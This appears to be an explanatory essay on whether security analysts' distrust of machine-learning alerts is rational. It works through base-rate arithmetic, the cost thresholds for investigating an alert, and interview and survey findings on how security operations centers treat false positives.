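# Is security analysts' skepticism of machine-learning detections rational?

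## What it means to distrust a detection, and when doubt is rational

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems and investigates security alerts. Its analysts depend on detectors, programs that watch network traffic, files and user accounts and flag whatever looks malicious. Many detectors now contain machine-learning models, and analysts often doubt the models' detections. Whether this doubt is rational depends partly on how good the models are and partly on what "doubt" means, because an analyst can think an alert is probably false and still have good reason to open it.

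### How an alert reaches an analyst

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for people who run security operations centers (SOCs), lists incident triage, analysis and response alongside wider duties such as vulnerability management and threat hunting. Some organizations staff their own SOCs, and others hire an outside provider that monitors many customers.

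For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers and found that each center handled alerts in a similar way. Detectors raise alerts, and a central platform, the security information and event management system (SIEM), collects them along with ordinary logs, converts everything to a common format and combines related events. An analyst then uses her knowledge of the network and the business that runs on it to decide whether the result is a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered arrangement in which Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and do forensic work.

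Some newer systems put more software between the detector and the analyst. *CORTEX* (2025), for instance, uses several language-model agents that mirror the roles of human analysts and fetch evidence with tools. An analyst who doubts the result may be doubting both the original detection and the agents' assessment of it.

### Rules and scores

Many detectors raise an alert when traffic matches a pattern in a rule that a person wrote. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose customer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command, and a rule against SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into a website's input) looked for it, so every sale set off an alert. The rule is crude, but anyone who can read it can immediately see what went wrong. Analysts can't always read such rules, because vendors often keep them secret.

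A learned model gets its pattern from past data through training, rather than from a person who writes it down. The model scores each new event, and software turns every event that scores above a threshold into an alert. The usual default threshold for a two-way classifier is a probability of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this default as most likely not optimal for the task at hand.

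A detection score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies, so about 90% of the alerts scored 90% are real. Some scores measure how unusual an alert is instead. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested one model that isolates unusual operational patterns and another that measures how far an alert departs from past benign ones. A high score from either model means that the alert is unusual, but many unusual alerts are harmless.

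### Counting right and wrong verdicts

An alert on an attack is a true positive, and an alert on a benign event is a false positive. When the detector raises no alert, the result is a false negative if the event was an attack and a true negative if it was benign.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) supplies figures for a worked case. The paper uses a simulation of an Air Force base's network from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One day of traffic contained 660,000 sessions, including 43 intrusion attempts. At the setting the paper recommends for that environment, one detector catches 72% of intrusions and flags 0.015% of benign sessions. Those rates give the following counts, rounded to the nearest session.

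| | Attack | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 31 true positives | 99 false positives | 130 |
| No alert | 12 false negatives | 659,858 true negatives | 659,870 |
| Total | 43 | 659,957 | 660,000 |

The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, here 43 in 660,000, or 0.0065%. The false positive rate is the share of benign events that the detector flags, here 99 in 659,957, or 0.015%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 31 in 130, or 24%. This detector wrongly flags only about one benign event in 6,700, but about three out of four of its alerts are false.

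People also use "false positive rate" for very different quantities. Alahmadi and colleagues took their title from a lead analyst's "99%", which meant that 99% of alerts are false, a precision of 1%. Ndichu and colleagues use the term for the analyst's errors rather than the detector's, defining it as the share of benign alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, alerts that fired as designed on activity with a legitimate explanation. Their example is a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java at companies that have many of them. In the table, a benign trigger counts as a false positive because there was no attack, but it isn't evidence that the detector is broken.

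### Three things called distrust

Suppose an analyst receives one of those 130 alerts and says she doesn't trust it. She may mean that she believes it is probably false, that she will put it low in her queue, or that she will close it without looking at it.

At a precision of 24%, the analyst is right to believe that an alert is probably false. Giving an alert low priority is a decision about the order of work, and it can be sensible even when she thinks the alert is real, if the machine involved holds nothing of value. Dismissing an alert means judging that it probably isn't worth investigating, and an alert that is probably false may still be worth investigating.

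*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, makes a similar distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behavior. Beliefs shape trust and trust shapes intentions, but circumstances can keep people from acting on those intentions. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. The same gap exists in a SOC. In a survey of 20 practitioners that Alahmadi and colleagues ran before their interviews, 47% said they process alerts according to the severity rating. An alert that repeatedly ranks below others may go unread without anyone having judged it false, so a log of unread alerts is poor evidence of what analysts believe.

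Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts that nobody decides on the "uninvestigated rate". They also list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts. Such a rule is the extreme case of dismissal, because it discards future alerts of a given kind before anyone has seen them.

Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly than most analysts would, to mean trust that falls short of what the automation can do. Overtrust is the opposite error. By that definition, an analyst who gives the alert a one-in-four chance of being real isn't distrustful, but one who gives it a one-in-a-hundred chance is.

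### Three tests of rationality

An analyst's estimate of the probability that an alert is a real attack should be close to the actual frequency of attacks among similar alerts. Bayes' theorem calculates that frequency from the base rate of attacks and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an attack is to trigger an alert than a benign event is (4,800 times in the table). Deciding which alerts count as similar matters as much as the arithmetic. If the analyst knows that a flagged server is running a scheduled backup, the detector's average precision no longer applies to that alert.

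An analyst's response to an alert should depend on the probability of an attack and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be optimal to act as if one thing is true even when something else is more probable. His example is a bank that refuses a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

**Trust should move in proportion to new evidence.** One more false alert from a detector with 24% precision should hardly change anyone's opinion of it, since about three in four of its alerts are expected to be false. Ten false alerts in a row would happen about 7% of the time by chance, and twenty in a row about 0.4% of the time, so a long enough run is a reason to suspect that something has changed. Those figures assume that the alerts are independent, which they often aren't in practice, because one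 misconfigured server can produce all twenty. An analyst who closes alerts unread learns nothing about the detector, and if she records them as false positives, her records will seem to confirm her low opinion of it.

An analyst can pass all three tests and still be wrong about a given alert. Researchers call the ideal "appropriate reliance", which means following a detector when it is right and overriding it (deciding against its verdict) when it is wrong. Nobody fully achieves this, because nobody knows in advance which verdicts are wrong.

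*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer measure. It measures how often a person who disagrees with a model ends up with the model's answer. It then calculates how well a rational decision-maker would have scored by accepting the model's answer equally often, but in the cases where the expected gain was largest. The comparison distinguishes following the model too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. An analyst who overrides a sensible number of alerts but chooses the wrong ones has the second problem, and telling her to trust the detector more won't fix it.

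### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *L* the loss that an investigation would avoid if it is, and *c* the cost of looking. Looking costs *c* whatever turns up. Not looking costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. So the analyst should investigate when

*pL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

An investigation is worth its cost when the probability of attack is above *c*/*L*, the action threshold. Orfila, Carbó and Ribagorda use the same rule in *Effectiveness evaluation of data mining based IDS* to decide whether to take countermeasures against a possible intrusion.

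Suppose investigating an alert costs *c* = $50, for perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, and ignoring a real attack costs *L* = $100,000. The threshold for investigating is then 50/100,000, or 0.05%. An alert that is 99% likely to be false still has a 1% chance of being real, which is twenty times the threshold. Ignoring it costs $1,000 on average, while investigating it costs $50. An analyst can therefore be right that the alert is almost certainly false and still have good reason to investigate it.

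Some papers count the cost of investigating an alert only when the alert is false, which changes the threshold from *c*/*L* to *c*/(*c* + *L*). Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) do this in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They assume a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm and get a threshold of 0.0909, where the simpler formula gives 0.1. When *c* is $50 and *L* is $100,000, the difference is negligible. In their simulation, a rule that escalates only alerts scored 0.7 or higher misses more attacks than their cost-based rule. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since raising a cutoff can only add misses, and the simulation involved no human analysts. It does show that escalating only when the model is fairly sure, which sounds cautious, can mean using a cutoff far from one that takes costs into account.

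Under this rule, investigating an alert isn't always worthwhile. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that probability, an average alert carries an expected loss of $10 under the same assumed costs, so a $50 investigation isn't worth it. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The rational policy is then to override the detector in the table at both extremes, never responding to an alarm if the base rate is below about 7 in 100 million, and treating every session as an intrusion, with or without an alarm, if the base rate is above 0.71%.

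The correct setting for a detector can make it look bad to analysts. The detector in the table also has a stricter setting, which catches 60% of intrusions and flags 0.002% of benign sessions. On the simulated day, it would have caught 26 attacks and raised 13 false alerts, for a precision of about two thirds. Most analysts would surely prefer that setting, but it would have missed 17 intrusions instead of 12. If one missed intrusion is as bad as 500 false alarms, the day's errors would have been equivalent to 8,513 false alarms, compared with 6,099 at the looser setting.

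The threshold depends on *c* and *L*, which are both hard to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and slower service for users as costs of a false alarm. For a miss, they count the damage done until someone finds the intruder and the repair afterwards. They note that companies are reluctant to share such figures. *L* includes only the loss that investigating would prevent, so it may be close to zero if another control has already blocked the attack. If *L* falls from $100,000 to $1,000, the threshold rises to 5%.

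The probability of attack that justifies acting on an alert differs from the one that justifies investigating it. If disconnecting a server costs $20,000 in lost business and would avert a $100,000 loss, an analyst should want at least a 20% probability of attack before disconnecting it, although 0.05% was enough to justify a look. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, and attribute this to a lack of trust after so many false positives. Some of that reluctance would be rational even if everyone trusted the detector.

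When time is short, *c* also includes the value of reading the alerts that the analyst has to skip. Suppose opening this alert means never opening another that has a 1% chance of being a $100,000 attack. Reading the other alert would have been worth $1,000 less the $50 of effort. Adding that $950 to the original $50 brings *c* for this alert to $1,000 and raises its threshold from 0.05% to 1%. If the other alert is only delayed by an hour, *c* rises only by the damage an intruder could do in that hour. Ghifiardi and Rachman describe triage in these terms, as a choice of which alerts are worth escalating when analyst capacity is limited and needless escalations delay more serious investigations. The same alert, with the same *p*, can therefore be worth opening in a quiet SOC but not in an overloaded one. But if the possible losses are equal, reading a 0.2% alert and skipping a 1% alert is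 a mistake at any staffing level.

### The two positions

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from an old tension in intrusion-detection research: acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Some argue that analysts are right to be skeptical. Attacks are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alerts, and its scores lose their meaning as networks and attackers change. Vendors also exaggerate what their products can do.

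The opposing view is that much of this skepticism is mistaken. People show algorithm aversion, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than they would give equally good advice from a person. Some intrusions have also succeeded after a detector detected them, because the people who received the alerts took them for false alarms.

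## What analysts say about machine-learning detections

Most of what researchers know about analysts' skepticism comes from interviews and surveys. Many respondents express doubts, but few of them triage alerts for a living. The complaints tend to be about particular kinds of error rather than algorithms in general.

### Models alongside rules

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The rest were engineers, researchers, developers and one penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems to find their weaknesses.

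Fourteen of the 18 interviewees had used or designed machine-learning tools, and ten used them together with rules. One researcher said that rules cover over 90% of detection in industry, and that models handle the rest by finding patterns people can't see. Six interviewees opposed relying on a model alone, and one manager wanted a human to be "the final button pusher". Some also called the technology overhyped. But most of the skepticism in these interviews was about relying solely on a model, and it coexisted with regular use of the tools.

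Mink and colleagues report that most interviewees regarded effectiveness, meaning correct classification, as a key obstacle to adopting machine-learning tools. Academic researchers often assume instead that security teams avoid models because models give no explanation for their output. The interview counts don't show that effectiveness mattered more than explanation. Ten interviewees named effectiveness as a factor in choosing tools, and ten named usability, which includes being able to understand a tool's output. Thirteen thought machine-learning tools had poor usability. The interviews do suggest that a good explanation won't make up for too many false alerts.

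One manager said that customers frustrated by a product's false positives will "immediately throw it out" and bring in another. An author can make a rule very narrow, but developers build models to generalize, so a model that catches unfamiliar attacks will also flag unfamiliar harmless activity. A researcher explained that keeping the false positive rate very low sometimes means losing many true positives.

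Interviewees would discard a tool for its false positives but not for its misses. They reasoned that every tool misses something and that other tools can catch what it misses. A developer added that differences in miss rates hardly matter, because an attacker only has to get in once. That argument is weak, since an attacker who needs one success still has a harder time against a detector that misses less. The point about other tools is better, because a miss does little harm if a second detector would catch the intrusion anyway.

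Analysts' skepticism may also reflect bias. They see false positives every day, but they learn about a miss only if something else reveals the intrusion. If they judge tools by the errors they see, they will give misses too little weight.

### The check engine light and the 72% verdict

A manager told Mink and colleagues that machine learning is, for most people, "like a check engine light". The light comes on when something is wrong, and the driver then has to spend time finding out what. The manager wanted alerts to include context and a suggested action.

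An alert without an explanation takes longer to investigate, so analysts have good reason to value a model's unexplained alert less than an equally accurate alert from a readable rule. If a $50 investigation becomes a $200 one, and a missed attack still costs $100,000, the probability of attack needed to justify investigating rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. Alerts between those two probabilities are no longer worth opening, even though the model is as accurate as before.

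The complaint about confidence scores is harder to defend. A researcher in the same study said that security people get nervous about a verdict with "72% confidence" because they want to be right or wrong, not 72% confident. If the score is calibrated, 72% is far above the 0.05% that justifies an investigation, and well above the 20% that would justify disconnecting the $20,000 server in the earlier example. A rule's alerts are also right only some of the time, but they don't come with a percentage. It would be more reasonable to doubt that 72% corresponds to any real frequency, but that wasn't the objection.

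Fourteen of the 18 initially thought a confidence score would help. One manager imagined a policy under which a person investigates anything below 70% certainty, and liked that executives could understand such a number. However, Raghvendra Singh found in 32 interviews that AI can reduce the number of alerts but adds the strain of interpreting explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*.

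Rules can be hard to understand too. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that it is easier to trace an alert back to a rule than to see why a model flagged something. But the manager who mentioned the check engine light described analysts searching for whoever wrote a rule to ask what it meant. Another interviewee checks rules and models for errors in much the same way, by running them on historical data. An analyst who distrusts models because they are opaque should also distrust a complicated rule that somebody else wrote.

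### Analysts who don't mind false positives

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives weren't a major issue for their systems. (The paper's introduction says that none of them did, but its table implies that one analyst and two managers considered them a major issue.) They complained much more about not knowing what was on their networks, which 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers raised as a problem.

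This seems to contradict both Mink and colleagues and the lead analyst who told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alerts are false. But analysts in a SOC can tolerate many false alerts if they can stop them from recurring. All of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees tune their systems by hand, correcting false positives as they find them, and one manager said his team had "a pretty good cycle" for this. Another warned that he could eliminate every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

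Kokulu and colleagues asked about SOC tools in general, and tuning may not work as well for models. An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study explained that fixing a rule can be as simple as adding a clause, while fixing a model means collecting a lot of data on the edge case and retraining. So the two studies are compatible if analysts are bothered less by the number of false alerts than by being unable to do anything about them. Neither study tested this directly.

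### What the percentages mean

Fifteen out of 18 is 83%, but with a group that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% even if Kokulu and colleagues had drawn their interviewees at random from all SOCs. They recruited mostly through people they knew and through referrals, so the true share could lie outside that range. Interviews on this scale can show that people hold an opinion and why they hold it, but not whether skepticism is more common in one study than in another or whether it has grown.

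Surveys have larger samples but other limitations. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 respondents to a survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. Among practitioners, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. They mostly complained about false positives and alert fatigue, trouble recognizing new threats, and confident but wrong output. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts, and all respondents worked for organizations that were adopting AI or planning to, so the sample excluded organizations that had rejected it.

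Vendors paid for the survey. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Swimlane, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security, a security company. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. Companies that sell AI have little to gain from a finding that AI disappoints, unless they can present their own product as the remedy.

Robbins (2026), who works for Swimlane, writes in *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* that only 37% of respondents say they actually trust AI, and recommends combining AI with fixed guardrails. No respondents said this. The 37% is what remains after subtracting the 63% who reported shortcomings from 100%. Reporting shortcomings is different from distrust, because people can trust a seriously flawed tool for some jobs and distrust one that has never failed them.

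The survey question closest to the subject was "How confident are you in AI-generated security decisions without human interaction", followed by a list of tasks and an instruction to select all that apply.

| Task | Respondents who selected it |
| --- | --- |
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Alert triage or prioritization | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
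| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

Alert triage also gets 37%, but this figure measures something quite different from Robbins's. Respondents were asked "how confident" they were but could only tick a box or leave it empty, so an empty box could mean mild doubt, strong distrust or no experience with the task. The question also covers only decisions that no human reviews, so an analyst who finds AI triage useful but checks it every time would sensibly leave the box empty. The 30% for confirming a real threat is therefore weak evidence of how many people would take an AI alert seriously enough to open it.

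In another 2026 survey, ISC2, an association of security professionals, questioned 856 people who work with AI. Sivesind (2026) writes in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* that AI isn't necessarily shortening their workday, because they now have to verify its output. Even so, ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* reports that 48% of respondents feel more optimistic about their long-term careers because of AI.

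### From false alerts to over-reliance

Mink and colleagues finished recruiting before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Kokulu and colleagues conducted their interviews even earlier. Neither study covers language models that read an alert, gather evidence and propose a verdict. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All 25 had experience with language models.

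As these practitioners delegated more to language models, they became more concerned about the opposite error, in which analysts rely too much on the model and miss attacks. Most preferred a triage tool that assists analysts to one that replaces them. False positives still occurred. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

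About half of the practitioners attributed unreliable output to missing context rather than to the model, and one engineer blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". An analyst with this view may distrust a model's verdicts in her own SOC but expect the same model to do well in a better-organized one.

Thurner and colleagues also recorded whether each claim came from practice or from imagining a future use, which few attitude studies do. A red teamer (someone who simulates attacks to test defenses) objected to using language models as anomaly detectors, saying "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". Participants were only imagining that use. An analyst who had tried a language model for triage found it too generic for his customers' systems. His complaint is better evidence about the tools than the red teamer's, which mostly shows what practitioners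 expect of an alarm.

### Whether analysts act on their doubts

A manager in Mink and colleagues' study said he knew nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating first. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), an information security officer said that people stop paying attention to a model when it produces alerts they can't explain. Both are describing other people's lack of trust, which leads them to check alerts in the first case and ignore them in the second.

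Observing analysts at work is more informative. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts in a working SOC who used an AI companion that looked up information and wrote reports for them. They were suspicious of the reports until screenshots let them verify the lookups. They read the reports, changed verdicts they disagreed with, and caught a few mistakes and hallucinations. Their doubt evidently led them to check the tool's work, but management hadn't officially approved it and they used it at their own risk, which would make most people careful. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also reports that analysts were skeptical at first and later used the tools selectively, in a SOC where they had helped to build them.

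Adoption figures don't settle the matter, because a company can buy a detector that its analysts then ignore. Bromiley reports that the share of organizations using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in the same year that reports of significant shortcomings rose from 45% to 63%. Doubt didn't stop organizations from buying, and Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described competitive pressure that left them few alternatives.

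Self-reports are least reliable about how analysts handle alerts, which is the behavior that matters most. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check a model's output, and analysts who close alerts without reading them have even more reason not to admit it.

### Whether the doubts are accurate

An analyst who says nine out of ten of a model's alerts are false is right if the SOC's records show a precision of about 10%. None of these interviews or surveys compared people's opinions with the record of the detector they were judging.

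SANS asked survey respondents how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction. About two thirds said at least once, and 9% said more than 20 times. We can't tell whether that is bad without knowing how often the tools gave advice. Twenty-one errors would be terrible if a tool gave advice 100 times, but if it gave advice 20,000 times, the error rate would be about one in a thousand.

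Many organizations couldn't supply the missing numbers. According to Bromiley, 37% track precision, 25% track the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% formally track the false positive rate. In *Why AI and automation do not equal better security*, from the Norwegian research institute NUPI, an analyst described trusting his "gut feeling" when sifting through alerts. Someone who has investigated thousands of alerts and learned how they turned out could have a quite accurate gut feeling about precision. That feeling is much less likely to be accurate about missed threats, because analysts seldom get feedback on them.

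A SOC could test whether its analysts' doubt is accurate by asking them to state a probability of attack whenever they close an alert, then having someone else fully investigate a random sample of the closed alerts. If an analyst typically says 5%, and 5% of her sampled alerts turn out to be real attacks, her doubt was accurate, even if closing the alerts was a mistake.

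## The argument that most alerts are false because attacks are rare

Even without such a test, an analyst can estimate how many of her alerts are real from the base rate of attacks and the detector's error rates. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) makes the classic argument that most alerts will be false.

### Bayes' theorem for alerts

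Let *I* stand for an intrusion and *A* for an alert. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an event is an intrusion, given that it set off an alert:

*P*(*I* | *A*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) / [*P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) + *P*(not *I*) × *P*(*A* | not *I*)]

Here *P*(*I*) is the base rate, *P*(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate (the share of intrusions that set off an alert), and *P*(*A* | not *I*) is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all events that are intrusions and set off an alert. The denominator is the share of all events that set off an alert. The result is the precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate.

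Axelsson introduces the theorem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000, so 100 people in a million have it. Of those 100, 99 test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Many people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy in the paper's title.

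For intrusion detection, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries about system activity) a day. He supposed that the site faces two attempted intrusions a day and that each leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector flags every intrusive record and only 1 in 100,000 benign ones, its precision is

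0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

or about two thirds (Axelsson gives 66%). If the detector catches 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2% even if the detector never misses anything. The table adds a row for a rate in between.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if it catches all intrusions | Precision if it catches 70% |
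| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alert is real are the odds of an attack before the alert, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false positive rate). At Axelsson's site the odds before an alert are 1 to 49,999, so an alert needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 to be as likely real as false. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.4, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. Axelsson therefore concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how well a detector performs. He doubted that any detector could achieve a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of intrusions.

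### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective and asked for measurements. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports some from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The researchers collected 115 million alerts from the center's network monitoring between 2018 and 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onward by cause.

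| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True attacks, in which someone got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The figure for true attacks is even lower than Axelsson's worst case, but the two aren't comparable, because Axelsson counted attempted intrusions. If Yang and colleagues had done the same, their precision would have been at least 27%. An automatic system had already blocked all the failed attempts in the table, and about 97% of them were scans, in which someone probes many machines for a way in. Ignoring a blocked scan does almost no harm, so the stricter count, which leaves out failed attempts, is better for an analyst choosing which alerts to open.

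Many of the benign triggers weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Penetration tests by outside security companies working with the SOC set off 2.7 million of them, mostly through tests for Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Another 2.6 million reported that logging had failed, so counting every benign trigger as a false positive means counting status messages too.

The alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022, all involving compromised accounts. In three, the intruder did things a network monitor would be unlikely to notice, such as taking credentials or sending a few phishing emails. Account owners discovered two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest. Eleven attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but these misses are a reason to be careful about raising alert thresholds to get rid of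 false alarms.

The center's network is unusually open because researchers elsewhere can use its computers, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines. Other SOCs may have quite different proportions.

### What the "99%" meant

The lead analyst who told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms are false positives added that "we still have to look at them". His SOC investigated each alarm even though he thought it was almost certainly false.

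The 99% figure was one person's impression rather than a count. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, ten of the 20 practitioners said how many alerts they handled and how many were legitimate. One reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another reported 50 in every 200, so precision in that small group ranged at least from 1% to 25%.

Alahmadi and colleagues attributed most of the false positives to benign triggers, and the Illinois data fit that view. Of the alerts there that weren't known attacks or attempts, at least two thirds were benign triggers. An analyst can learn what causes them. If she knows which addresses belong to the company's own scanners, she can set aside the alerts they trigger, and the remaining ones are more likely to be real. If the Illinois analysts had set aside every benign trigger and every blocked attempt that the researchers identified, true attacks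 would have made up 0.03% of the remaining alerts, four times their share of all alerts. However, the researchers had to do extensive manual work with two of the SOC's analysts to identify the benign triggers.

The 99% is not a fact about artificial intelligence, though people sometimes treat it as one. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, while 90% used intrusion-detection systems. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked why so few SOCs had adopted machine learning, one lead analyst said that such platforms produce many false alarms themselves. He reasoned that a model learns what is normal, but people don't "do the same stuff every day". This is a sensible worry about models that look for unusual behavior, but it is not a measurement of their false-alarm rate.

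The Illinois alerts came from rules too. Bayes' theorem works the same way whether a person wrote the pattern or a model learned it, so the rarity of attacks is no reason to trust a model less than a rule with the same error rates.

### Whether an alert that is 98% likely to be false is worth opening

In the bottom row of Axelsson's case, an alert is 98% likely to be false. Its 2% chance of involving an intrusion is still about a thousand times the 0.002% chance for a record picked at random. With the earlier costs of $50 for an investigation and $100,000 for a missed attack, an alert is worth opening if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.05%, and 2% is forty times that. Opening all 102 alerts would cost $5,100 a day, while ignoring them would cost $200,000.

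The first of two problems with this reply is staffing. If each investigation takes an hour, getting through 102 alerts in an eight-hour day takes about 13 people. Axelsson's site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. She could open eight alerts a day, which gives her about an 8% chance of opening the one for any particular intrusion. That chance is low, but it is still worth far more than her time costs, so a staff shortage justifies leaving most of the alerts unopened but not ignoring them all.

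The more serious problem is that Axelsson counted attempts, and most attempts fail. If only one in 100 ignored attempts would do $100,000 of damage, ignoring an attempt costs $1,000 on average. The action threshold then rises to 5%, so the 2% alert is no longer worth opening. The probability and the loss have to refer to the same events, so an analyst who counts every scan as an attack can't also assume that every attack costs $100,000.

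Axelsson thought that, with low precision, the security officer would quickly learn to "safely ignore all alarms". The 2000 journal version, pages of which Beznosov (2012) reproduces in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, has "(un)safely" instead. The change matters because an officer who ignores all 102 alarms also ignores both intrusions. Bayes' theorem shows how many alarms are false, but it doesn't show that ignoring them is safe or that people really do stop responding.

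The skeptic has a much better case at the Illinois center, where the average alert had only a 0.0077% probability of being part of a true attack, far below the threshold. It would not have been sensible to investigate all 14.4 million alerts, which would have cost $721 million at $50 each, when the center recorded only three successful attacks in that period.

This conclusion depends partly on the unknown alerts, some of which could belong to undiscovered attacks. If about one in 560 unknown alerts did, the average alert would reach the 0.05% threshold. Nobody knows whether the true figure is close to that.

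The argument also applies only to the average alert. Yang and colleagues gave each machine a daily score that was higher when it set off rarer kinds of alert, and all three attacks stood out from most other activity. The score might do worse on new attacks, because there were only three and they chose to present the measures that best separated those attacks from everything else. But the result is still a good reason to open the unusual alerts first, even in a SOC where opening a random alert would waste money.

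### One attack, many alerts

Of the 1,114 alerts from true attacks, 1,101 came from a single intrusion. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. Two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines, and it then tried more than a thousand times to log in to them. Nearly all of these attempts set off alerts. An analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after the first alert. The other two attacks in the period produced 12 alerts and one alert.

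The 0.01% therefore comes mostly from one noisy server. Without that intrusion, only 13 of 14.4 million alerts would have come from true attacks, or less than one in a million. If the same intruder had tried ten times as many logins, precision might have risen nearly tenfold, although the detector would have been no better.

An analyst can find one intrusion without opening 1,101 alerts, because they only have to decide whether to investigate the server, and the number of alerts is itself evidence. In a four-hour window, the average machine on the network had 0.14 alerts, and this server had 1,100.

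Several alerts together can be convincing even when each one alone is weak. At Axelsson's site, one alert with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a 2% probability of intrusion. Two such alerts about the same event, if independent, have a combined ratio of one million, which gives a probability of about 95%. Alerts from the same detector are rarely independent, because whatever caused one false alert will probably cause another, so a repeated alert raises the probability by less than this. A second alert from a different kind of detector raises it more.

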